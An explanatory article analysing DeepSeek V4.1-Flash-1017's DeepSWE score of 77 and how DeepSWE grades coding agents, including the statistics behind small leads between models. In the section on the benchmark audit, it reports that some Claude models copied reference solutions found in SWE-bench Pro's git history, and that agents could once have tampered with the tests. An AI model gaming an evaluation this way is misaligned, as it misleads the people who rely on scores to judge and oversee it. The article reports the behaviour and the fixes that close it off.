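# DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017: benchmark scores, cost per task and the published performance–cost curve

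## What DeepSeek released and claimed in October 2026

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the large language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026 (the "1017" in the name is the month and day). It published two images with the model, a table of benchmark scores and a chart that plots the score on one benchmark, a coding test named DeepSWE, against the average cost of an attempt. The table lists a DeepSWE score of 77 for the model, compared with 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

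DeepSeek sells access to its models and also gives the models away. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company has begun preparing for a stock market listing in Shanghai, so both investors and customers have reason to read its scores closely.

### An update to the September model

The October release is the second version of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) launched the first on 10 September, in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, as the smallest model of a new family. Until then, "Flash" had been the company's cheaper line, below its flagship, V4-Pro. DeepSeek said V4.1-Flash was better than V4-Pro. On 14 September it began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash at Flash prices, and will do so until a V4.1-Pro is released.

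The model's design partly explains its low price. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, but it uses only 8 billion of them on a given piece of text while reading and 16 billion while writing. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a set-up guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running language models, explains the difference. The model's 40 layers of computation are split into two halves, and reading a prompt needs only the first. Coding work like that in DeepSWE involves a lot of reading, so cheap reading matters more there than in a short chat.

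None of this changed in October. According to vLLM, the two versions have the same architecture and configuration and differ only in their weights. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that prices were unchanged and that the model was still called deepseek-flash in DeepSeek's API, the paid interface that customers' programs use to reach it.

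The unchanged name is convenient for customers but can mislead anyone who compares test results, because tests of "deepseek-flash" from early October and from November cover two different models. Anyone who wants the September version back has to download it. vLLM's guide labels that version 0909 because vLLM dates the launch a day earlier than DeepSeek does.

Both versions have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek put the October weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reported that the release also includes the code needed to run the model and instructions for setting it up. The files take up about 511 gigabytes, and vLLM's guide lists a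 minimum of 614 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processors, which a machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips exceeds. Such a machine is beyond a hobbyist's reach but well within that of a university or a testing firm, which can therefore check the model without going through DeepSeek.

### How an agent does a coding task

The claims are mostly about agents, which are language models that work on a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Suppose a small business has a program that turns orders into invoices, and somebody asks for an option that lets each customer choose how dates appear.

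A language model can only produce text, so it needs a second program, called the harness, to open files and run programs. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the commands it may use. The model outputs a command, such as a search for every file that contains the word "date". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the record back. The model might then output commands to open one of the files, change the code and run the program's tests, each in turn. If a test fails, the harness sends back the error message and the model tries again. The work ends when the model marks it as finished or the harness reaches a limit. The invoice option might take a dozen steps, and a harder request many more.

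A model's performance can vary between harnesses because the harness determines which tools the model can use, how much of a long error message it sees and when it stops. In its announcement of the October model, DeepSeek (2026) recommends a particular version of its own DeepSeek Harness "for the best experience". It also lists CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, both made by the Chinese company Tencent, among the products it tuned the model for.

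Everything that passes between the harness and the model is measured in tokens, the units of text in which models read, write and are billed. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, so "invoice" might be a single token and a name in the code such as invoice_date_format several. The request, search results and file contents are input tokens, while the commands, the new code and the reasoning the model writes out before it acts are output tokens. What the model writes at one step usually comes back as input at the next, so the user of a long-winded agent can pay for the extra text first as output and again as input.

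How much working the model writes depends on a setting, reasoning effort. At low effort the agent in the example might go straight to the first file with "date" in it. At high effort it might first write several pages on which parts of the program print dates and what could break, which takes longer and costs more but gives it a better chance of catching the one report that formats its dates differently. For V4.1-Flash the setting is a number from 1 to 100, with names for a few of the values. The names do not mean the same thing everywhere, as the values in vLLM's guide show:

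| Name of the setting | Effort on DeepSeek's API | Effort in the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | 25 |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | not offered | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |

Two people who test the model "at high" may therefore be running it quite differently. DeepSeek's published scores come from effort 100. According to vLLM, DeepSeek's September technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), found that efforts of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens. If that still holds for the October weights, results at effort 100 are a poor guide to the cost and accuracy a user would get at a cheaper setting.

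### The wording of the claims

In its English announcement, DeepSeek says the new model performs better on benchmarks, finishes tasks faster and writes shorter outputs than the previous version. It calls this "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost", which means that at least one of the two is better and neither is worse. The claim compares the model only with the September version of V4.1-Flash, not with Claude or GPT.

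The Chinese text, available in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 新版本* (2026) on the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix, or ifeng), makes a stronger claim that the English announcement omits. Its heading makes the same claim of a Pareto improvement, but the text underneath adds that the model reached a new Pareto optimum of performance and cost in several harnesses. This means that no other model is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A model could be a Pareto improvement on its predecessor without being a Pareto optimum if a rival remained both cheaper and better.

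DeepSeek's evidence for the separate parts is uneven.

The higher scores are the best-supported claim. They appear in the benchmark table, which is included as an image in both languages, and DeepSeek ran the tests of its own model. The Next Web reported at the time that the September version scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, so the update gained about three points there. The gains were larger on other tests. vLLM reports a rise from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, and from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, taken without tools. DeepSeek's September table listed Claude Opus 5 at 56.3 on that exam. Even after the update, V4.1-Flash was far behind a model that it beats on DeepSWE, so its 77 on DeepSWE should not be read as general superiority.

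DeepSeek says the new version completes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, but the text of its announcement gives no running times or token counts for either version. The Chinese text cites the chart for both lower cost and higher speed. The chart plots score against cost, so it cannot show speed and can reflect output length only indirectly, through cost.

Cost per task is still useful as indirect evidence of shorter outputs, because the price list and the design haven't changed since September. A lower cost would mean either that the agent uses fewer tokens or that more of its tokens fall into cheaper categories, such as text the provider has already stored or work done outside peak hours. If the chart shows a real saving over the September version at the same prices, the claim about shorter outputs becomes much more believable.

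According to its caption, the chart plots DeepSWE v1.1 pass@1 against cost per task for the October model, run with the mini-swe-v2 harness. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts at a benchmark's tasks that pass its checks, and cost per task is the average bill for one attempt. The harness is presumably the second version of mini-swe-agent, which DeepSWE uses. DeepSeek does not name it among the products it tuned the model for. This slightly strengthens the chart as evidence, because the result does not depend on the company's own harness. But the chart is no direct evidence about CodeBuddy or DeepSeek Harness, where many customers will use the model. It also covers only one harness, so it does not fully support the Chinese claim about "several".

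DeepSeek also claims that the model can build whole projects from scratch, and credits this to reinforcement learning with self-feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. "Self-feedback" suggests that the model's own assessments help decide which attempts were better, but the announcement does not explain the method. It supports the claim with four demonstrations instead of scores, including a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a recreation of the video game Portal 2. The demonstrations do not show how often such requests fail.

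### Two sets of rivals

It is easy to run the table and the chart together, because both feature DeepSWE. They do not have the same rivals in them.

The table compares the October model with two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *GLM-5.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol en DeepSWE* (Blanco, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model from Z.ai. The American models' scores, 73 and 74, are the same as in DeepSeek's September table.

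The chart reportedly compares the model with a newer group of models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A month before DeepSeek's update, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) had already ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second in a test of agents on the private code of real companies.

V4.1-Flash's headline lead, 77 against 74 and 73, is over models whose makers had already released successors. The lead does not make it the best coding model of October 2026, and DeepSeek does not claim that it does. Against the newer models, the case for V4.1-Flash has to be based on value for money. A model that scores well below a rival can still be a sensible choice if it is cheaper and no other model at its price scores higher.

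### What a reader has to settle

Whether the claims hold up depends on a handful of questions, and the announcement answers none of them fully.

- What has an agent actually done when it earns a point on DeepSWE, and how much would the score move if somebody simply ran the test again? A lead of three points may be larger or smaller than that.
- Did the models in the table work under the same conditions, with the same harness and comparable reasoning effort, and who ran the tests of the rivals?
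- Which prices are behind the cost per task? DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours as at other times, and the caption does not give the rate.
- Does the chart support only the modest claim, that the October version improves on the September one, or also the stronger Chinese one, that no rival beats it on score and cost together?
- Do people outside DeepSeek, working with the API or with the downloaded weights, get similar results?

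## How DeepSWE turns an agent's work into a score

An agent earns a point on DeepSWE by adding a feature to an existing open-source program so that a set of hidden tests passes. The startup Datacurve released the benchmark in May 2026, with 113 tasks from 91 repositories. Entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent index of the tasks, lists 35 in TypeScript, 34 each in Go and Python, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. It classes 106 of the 113 as feature requests.

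Older coding benchmarks take their tasks from changes that developers have made to public projects. The problem, discussion and solution are all online, so a model may have been trained on them, which is known as contamination. Datacurve had its tasks written from scratch, often by maintainers of the projects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that nobody merges the solutions into the projects, so they don't appear in later copies of the code.

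### One task from prompt to verdict

One of the TypeScript tasks is to add support for config files to Cliffy, a library for building programs that people run by typing commands. In Datacurve's summary, a command should be able to load settings from a file, merge them with other settings and work out which value takes precedence. Users could then save the options they always use in a file instead of typing them each time.

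The agent gets a written description of what the feature should do, and has to find the right files and decide how to change them. DeepSWE prompts average 2,158 characters, and the shortest is 471, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. Datacurve's solutions add an average of 668 lines of code across seven files, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro, an older benchmark maintained by Scale AI, add an average of 120 lines across five files, and its prompts are twice as long as DeepSWE's.

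The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the project and the software needed to run it. Entrpi lists two processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 90 minutes. The agent has no general internet access, because it might look up the answer online. Pier, the program Datacurve uses to run the benchmark, opens only the connections the agent needs, such as the one to the language model.

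From here the work goes much as it did with the invoice program, but it takes longer. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a post on the current version of the benchmark, lists averages of 70 to 149 steps per attempt for eight models. At the end the agent commits its changes, meaning it records them in Git, the system that keeps the project's history. Only committed changes count, so an agent that wrote correct code but didn't commit it would score zero.

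Grading takes place in a second, clean container. According to Datacurve's official description of the benchmark, *DeepSWE*, Pier extracts the agent's commits as a patch (a list of the lines added and removed) and applies it to a fresh copy of the project. The verifier, a program written by hand for each task, then runs the project's existing tests to check whether the agent has broken anything, and new tests, which the agent never sees, to check whether the feature works. Entrpi counted a median of 38 new tests per task, ranging from 1 to 192.

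For Cliffy, a new test could create a config file that sets a port number to 8000, run a command that specifies 9000 and check which number the program uses. The result would not depend on how many functions the agent had written for this or what it had named them. In SWE-bench Pro, the tests come from the change that the project's developers merged. Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, explains in the talk *DeepSWE* that these tests can fail a correct solution because it lacks a private function that the original author wrote.

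Datacurve tried to measure how much this helps. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that SWE-bench Pro's verifiers had accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, while DeepSWE's figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. The judge can be wrong too, so these are rates of disagreement between two automatic graders. But the gap is far too large to be explained by a few errors, unless the judge had a systematic bias toward DeepSWE's verifiers.

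DeepSWE scores each attempt as all or nothing. An agent that passes 37 of 38 new tests gets the same zero as one that passes none, although the verifier also stores the fraction passed. According to VentureBeat, a common failure among Claude models was to build only one of two parallel features in a request, such as the version of a function that waits for its result but not the version that doesn't. That omission fails the whole attempt on DeepSWE, although a user might fix it with one more prompt.

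### From verdicts to a percentage

Datacurve runs each model on the full set of tasks four times at each reasoning effort it tests. The headline score is pass@1, the share of all scored attempts that pass. The leaderboard data also include pass@4, the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of the four runs. Suppose a benchmark had only four tasks:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Passes |
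|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Seven of the 16 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 44%. The model solves three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@4 is 75%. Pass@1 is closer to what users get when they ask once and take the result. Pass@4 measures how often the model can solve a task within four attempts, but to benefit from it, a user would have to try four times and recognise a correct attempt without the hidden tests.

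The example also shows why one run is not enough. The same model scores 50% in three of the runs and 25% in the other. With 113 tasks, scores vary less between runs. Four full runs make 452 attempts, so a three-point lead, like the one DeepSeek reports over Claude Opus 5, is about 14 more successful attempts.

Some attempts end before they can be graded, and how they are counted can change the score. According to Epoch AI, an attempt counts as a failure if it runs out of time or overflows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Datacurve leaves out attempts that stop because of an error at the model's provider or in the test equipment. In the example, if one of the attempts at task D had ended in a provider error, the score would have risen from 44% to 47% (seven out of 15), whereas a timeout would have left it at 44%.

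This happened on a larger scale in June, when a US government directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 partway through the tests. Datacurve lost 73 of 2,260 attempts and calculated the pass rates from the rest. That seems fair, since the model hadn't failed the lost attempts.

The time-out rule is harder to apply fairly. Since version 1.1, Datacurve has not published running times because they depend so much on the host machine and how busy the provider is. But a busy provider can still push a slow attempt past the 90-minute limit, and the delay then counts against the model.

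### Why every model gets the same harness

All the scores on Datacurve's leaderboard come from running models in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately plain harness. SWE-bench, the project behind an older family of coding benchmarks, also uses it to compare models and describes it as a simple loop in a minimal command-line environment, with no special tools. If Datacurve tested Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex, a three-point difference could come from the models or from the harnesses. Because every model runs in the same harness, most of the difference should come from the models.

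The drawback is that readers can learn little about those products from DeepSWE scores. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to edit files with particular tools, but mini-swe-agent has none of them, so the models must make every edit with ordinary typed commands. VentureBeat listed this among the limitations that Datacurve acknowledges, because it could keep some models from performing at their best.

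Datacurve checked whether the plain harness was a handicap and concluded that it matched or beat the companies' own harnesses, but the evidence is thin. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026), an independent review of the benchmark, points out that the check covered ten tasks, with one run for each combination of model and harness and no margins of error. With ten tasks, one lucky success adds ten percentage points to a score. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Pro, where the solutions are much shorter than DeepSWE's.

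A single line in the prompt can change how an agent works. SWE-bench Pro's prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests, and VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in only 28% and 18% of attempts there, respectively. On DeepSWE, which has no such instruction, both did so in more than 80% of attempts. A harness adds its own instructions, so changing the harness probably affects the score in some cases.

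Pier can also run Claude Code, Codex and a few other products on the same tasks, so anyone willing to pay for the runs can compare them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, takes this approach to coding benchmarks in general. Under its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it lists every combination of model, harness and settings as a separate entry. This makes it easier to choose a product but harder to tell which model is better.

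### The audit and version 1.1

Every DeepSWE task comes with a reference solution written by Datacurve's task writer. In the main test of the first version, Kim applied each solution to its project and ran the verifier, which should have passed all 113. On the first try, all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a software component. On the second, four failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Those four were tasks for the projects LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub.

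Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were flaky (passing or failing at random) or the software around them had changed since Datacurve built the containers. If no solution could pass those four tasks, the highest possible score would be 96.5%, which would lower every model's score without favouring any model. Flaky tests are worse for a comparison because they can lower one model's score without affecting another's.

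Hacker News users found another possible fault. Every attempt they checked on one task had failed, apparently because the tests could not connect to a web browser. That task is not among Kim's four, so running the reference solutions may not catch every problem of this kind.

Datacurve published version 1.1 in June, about two weeks after the audit. It kept the 113 tasks, removed flaky tests from some of them and fixed what it called dependency drift, where a project stops working properly because software it relies on has changed. Kim had suggested three causes, including these two. It is easy to check whether all four reference solutions now pass, since Kim's whole test took less than an hour and cost under a dollar.

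The larger changes in version 1.1 make cheating harder. Datacurve had seen cheating in its own study of SWE-bench Pro, whose containers included the project's later history and with it the correct solution. Some Claude models found and copied the solution. According to VentureBeat, copying accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in the sample and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and the two leading GPT models never did.

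The loophole was in SWE-bench Pro, and there is no evidence that a model used it to gain points on DeepSWE. Datacurve did see that if developers had independently added a similar feature to one of the projects, an agent might have found their code in the history. It searched the projects and found no such case as of 5 June, so the scores from the first version are free of this problem. Version 1.1 deletes all history after the task's starting point anyway.

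It also moved the grading to the separate container. In the first version, the tests ran in the agent's own container, so the agent could in principle have tampered with the test software. Now only the patch leaves that container. The verifier also reports every test by name, so a test that the agent had disabled would show up as missing.

Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and reasoning effort before and after these repairs, on versions 1.0 and 1.1. Eight of the scores changed by less than four points, while GPT-5.5 at medium effort gained six and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine. The order at the top stayed the same. Part of the change is ordinary variation between runs, but a three-point lead doesn't show that one model is better if the two scores come from different versions.

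### Objections that remain

The score reflects only whether the code works, not how well it is written. A patch can pass every test and still be so convoluted, or so unlike the rest of the project, that no maintainer would accept it. Hacker News commenters raised this in the benchmark's first days, and version 1.1 did not change it. Shi has said that Datacurve wants to explore adding a language model as a second judge, though mainly to allow shorter prompts and accept a wider range of solutions.

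Artificial Analysis added DeepSWE to its index of coding agents in June 2026 and replaced it in October with FrontierCode, which does grade a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. FrontierCode is probably the better benchmark for someone who plans to use an agent's code in a product for years. DeepSWE is still useful for judging whether an agent can get a complicated feature to work at all, which has to come first.

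Contamination is a more serious problem for DeepSeek's claim. Datacurve's tasks were new in May, but the company published them with their reference solutions and also lets visitors browse the agents' attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, a database entry on the benchmark, adds 36,289 individual pass and fail results but no solutions. When DeepSeek released its update in October, the answers had been online for almost five months. A model trained on them could score higher without being a better programmer. Their availability doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on them, by accident or otherwise, and the same concern applies to every other model released in the autumn. But Datacurve's description of the benchmark at launch as "contamination free" no longer holds for new models.

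The choice of tasks limits how widely a score applies. Only four of the 113 tasks are bug fixes, and Shi concedes that finding bugs and reorganising existing code take up a much larger share of a programmer's time. None of the tasks use Java or C++. All the projects are open source with at least 500 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, so results may differ on a company's large, badly documented private code base.

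Datacurve also has a commercial interest. In their launch notice, *Datacurve*, founders Ge and Lee offer coding data for training to the kind of companies whose models the benchmark ranks. A hard and widely quoted test creates demand for such data. I see no sign in the results that this has tilted the ranking, and outsiders can look for one in the published tasks and attempts.

### What to record before comparing two scores

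DeepSWE is free for anyone to run, and many of the scores in circulation come from the developers of the models. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a site that collects them, shows how much the conditions differ:

| Setting | On Datacurve's leaderboard | In scores from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark | 1.1 since June 2026 | 1.0 in some older results |
| Harness and its version | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code (Moonshot), mini-swe-agent 2.4.5 (MiniMax), its own harness (Nex-AGI) |
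| Reasoning effort | a separate entry for each level | usually the highest |
| Number of runs | four | three (Meituan), five (Anthropic) |
| Context limit | listed for each model | 256,000 tokens (Alibaba), 512,000 (MiniMax), 1 million (Meituan) |
| Who ran the test | Datacurve | usually the model's developer |

Effort can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In figures that Anthropic published in July, one of its models scored 11 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. An attempt that exceeds the context limit counts as a failure, so some long attempts may succeed if a developer allows four times as much text.

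The choice of harness deserves a closer look when a developer has tried several. Alibaba's Qwen team ran its models in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported each model's higher score. Taking the better of two results raises a score slightly even if the harnesses are equally good, because chance also affects which result is higher.

For DeepSeek's 77, LLM Reference has no entry for the number of runs or the context limit.

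## Comparing the 77 with the scores of rival models

DeepSeek's announcement of the October model doesn't give the number of runs or the context limit either. The best guide to both is DeepSeek's model card for the September version, which AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces. That version scored 74.2 on DeepSWE. DeepSeek ran it eight times on each of the 113 tasks, in mini-swe-agent at effort 100, with a context limit of 1 million tokens and a cap of 500 steps per attempt. The total of 904 attempts is twice what Datacurve makes for a leaderboard entry. If DeepSeek kept the same procedure in October, which is likely but unconfirmed, a score of 77.0 means that about 696 of 904 attempts passed.

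DeepSeek also published step-by-step instructions for repeating the September test, so outsiders can check the company's scores for its own models, but the rivals' scores are harder to trace.

### Where the 74 and the 73 come from

The September card lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0 without giving a source for either. DeepSeek probably copied these scores from a page that shows only whole percentages. It didn't round every score itself, since the same row has Kimi K3 at 67.5 and GLM-5.3 at 66.9, and two neighbouring scores would both end in .0 by chance only about one time in a hundred. Datacurve's leaderboard shows only whole percentages, according to LLM Reference. But LLM Reference credits its own entries for these two models to their developers, although it uses Datacurve's results for several others, so the zeros don't prove where DeepSeek got the scores.

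The source of GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly matters. OpenAI's launch table of 9 July lists 72.7, which rounds to 73, and the 0.3-point difference equals a third of a task.

It matters much more for Opus 5. LLM Reference lists scores that Anthropic published on 24 July, averaged over five runs, ranging from 57.7 at low effort to 68.8 at maximum effort. These scores are almost certainly for Opus 5, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has the same date. The maximum-effort score is 5.2 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table, a difference of about six tasks.

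Reasoning effort can't explain the gap, because 68.8 is already the result at maximum effort. Luck may explain some of it. The likeliest cause is the harness, which LLM Reference does not name for Anthropic's result. DeepSeek's own tests show how much a harness can matter. The company ran the September version of V4.1-Flash in eight set-ups, three of them modes of its own DeepSeek Harness, with the same limits on context and steps. It did this for DeepSWE and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line test:

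| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

On DeepSWE, the best and worst results with identical weights differ by 8.7 points. The 5.2-point gap with Opus 5 is smaller than that, even before accounting for time limits, context limits or the treatment of provider errors.

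DeepSeek's table uses the higher of two scores for Opus 5, 74 instead of Anthropic's 68.8. The lower score would have widened DeepSeek's lead to more than eight points. If the 74 does come from mini-swe-agent, it is also the fairer score to compare with the 77.

The September version's score varied by harness. It was highest in mini-swe-agent, which few people use for daily work, about four points lower in Claude Code and almost nine points lower in Codex. DeepSeek can't be blamed for reporting the result from the benchmark's official harness. The model also did well in the plain harnesses on Terminal-Bench, so its higher score in mini-swe-agent doesn't look like the result of special preparation for DeepSWE. But the October announcement doesn't break down the score by harness, and a customer who works in Codex shouldn't expect 77.

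### How much a lead of three points means

Each of the 113 tasks is worth 0.88 points, so a three-point difference is about 3.4 tasks. Whether that difference is large depends on how much the scores would vary by chance.

Chance affects the scores in two ways. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The 113 tasks are also a small sample of the features somebody might ask for. If Datacurve's writers had written 113 other tasks of the same kind, some would have suited one model and some the other, and both scores would have been different.

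For a single run, the usual estimate of the two effects together is the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.77 and n = 113, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/113), or about 0.040, which is four points. The true score, meaning the one the model would get on an endless supply of such tasks, lies within two standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time. For DeepSeek's model that range goes from 69 to 85.

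Opus 5 scored 74, with a standard error of 4.1 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.1²), or 5.7 points. The three-point lead is about half of that. Two equally good models would score at least three points apart about 60% of the time.

That calculation assumes one run per model, and DeepSeek probably made eight. Extra runs do help, but only against the first kind of luck. With k runs of every task, the formula becomes

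SE = √((B + W/k)/n)

W is the variation between attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. B is the variation between tasks, which exists because some are harder than others. The two add up to p(1 − p), so with one run the formula is the same as before. More runs shrink W/k towards zero but do not change B.

How p(1 − p) divides between B and W depends on the model. If it divides equally, the standard errors for a score of 77 are as follows, in points:

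| Runs | From the attempts | From the choice of tasks | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Increasing the number of runs from four to eight doubles the cost and gains almost nothing. Datacurve would have to write more tasks to reduce the figures in the middle column.

The margins on Datacurve's leaderboard help in judging the scores in the first column. Epoch AI describes them as run-to-run intervals, so they don't include variation from the choice of tasks. In June, Datacurve listed Claude Fable 5 at 70% ±4 and GPT-5.5 at 67% ±6, each after four runs. These margins are wide partly because four runs are too few for a reliable estimate of how much a score varies. Still, a three-point gap is smaller than either margin.

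Both models had the same tasks, so the second kind of luck partly cancels when their scores are compared. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower both scores, and treating the scores as independent ignores that. A paired comparison accounts for it by looking at the difference between the models on each task instead of the difference between their totals.

Suppose each model ran once, and DeepSeek's model passed 87 tasks and Opus 5 passed 84. Tasks that both passed or both failed don't help distinguish the models. If they disagreed on only three tasks, DeepSeek's model passed all three. Were the models equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and three tosses land on the same side a quarter of the time. If they instead disagreed on 27 tasks, split 15 to 12, fair coins would give a split at least that uneven about 70% of the time. The first case is better evidence of a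 real difference despite the same totals, although neither is convincing.

With several runs, the method is the same, except that each task yields a difference between two pass rates. The standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the 113 differences. A three-point lead is at least two standard errors only if s is no more than 16 percentage points. With eight runs, one more success on a task raises its pass rate by 12.5 points, so the models would have to perform almost identically on nearly every task, with DeepSeek's slightly ahead. If attempts vary as much as in the table above, chance alone would bring s to about 15 points.

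Models from different companies are unlikely to be that similar. On another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with 33 solved tasks each, but they had not all solved the same tasks.

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 and Opus 5 are therefore roughly tied, with DeepSeek's model slightly ahead. Its lead is half a standard error, which, without other evidence, makes it roughly 70% likely that it is the better model at such tasks. Even a tie would be notable for one of DeepSeek's cheaper models.

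The gain over the September version is about as small, at 2.8 points. A paired comparison could be more informative here, because the two versions share a design and probably succeed on many of the same tasks. DeepSeek must have the results for each task from both rounds of tests. If it published them, anyone could do the calculation in a few minutes.

### Other scores on the same benchmark

By November, LLM Reference had collected DeepSWE v1.1 scores for 32 models. These include the highest ten, along with the three older rivals for which it has a separate source:

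| Model | Score | Date of entry (2026) | Harness | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0 | 12 October | not recorded | Meta |
| Muse Wonder | 78.8 | 12 October | not recorded | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9 | 17 October | mini-swe-agent | Google DeepMind |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 77.0 | 17 October | mini-swe-agent, version 2 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 23 October | Claude Code | Moonshot |
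| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3 | 9 November | not named | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | 74.2 | 10 September | mini-swe-agent | DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 22 September | mini-swe-agent | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 22 September | mini-swe-agent | Datacurve |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 73.7 | 19 October | mini-swe-agent 2.4.5 | MiniMax |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 9 July | not recorded | OpenAI |
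| Claude Opus 5 | 68.8 | 24 July | not named | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 22 September | mini-swe-agent | Datacurve |

DeepSeek's model ranks fourth, but its rank means little because the top ten scores are all within 5.3 points, or six tasks, of each other. Rerunning the ten models on 113 new tasks could easily change the order. Claude Opus 5 would also be in this group if its score were the 74 in DeepSeek's table.

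The seven highest scores all come from developers' own tests. One innocent reason is that companies publish their scores on launch day, while Datacurve can only test a model afterwards. Companies may also choose favourable settings or publish only good scores. We can't tell from the list which of these reasons matters more. The list allows one direct comparison, and it is reassuring about DeepSeek's table, which puts Kimi K3 at 67.5, a point below Datacurve's own result.

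Some neighbouring scores aren't really comparable with the 77. Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, where the September version of DeepSeek's model lost more than four points. The harness may not affect Kimi in the same way, but Kimi's 75.5 is weak evidence that it is the worse model.

The same goes for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.3 in Anthropic's tests, 5.5 points above Opus 5's 68.8. If Anthropic used the same set-up for both models, and if Opus 5 really does get 74 under the conditions behind DeepSeek's table, then Fable 5.2 might get 79 or 80 under those conditions. That estimate depends on both assumptions, so it can't replace a test. But the scores of 77 and 74.3 don't show that DeepSeek has overtaken Anthropic's best model.

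The cleanest comparison would be with GPT-6 Astra, but Datacurve itself apparently hasn't run the October model under the conditions that gave Astra 74.1. As of 21 November, the only score LLM Reference listed for the October model was the 77.0 from DeepSeek's release.

### Were Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the right rivals?

When DeepSeek released its update, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than three months old and Opus 5 was almost three months old. Opus 5 was not Anthropic's best model at release. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already generally available.

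There is still a decent case for keeping the September table's rivals in the October one, because readers can see what the update changed without also having to allow for new competitors. Some of the newest models also appeared too late to include. Meta introduced Muse Wonder five days before DeepSeek's release, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out on the same day as the release.

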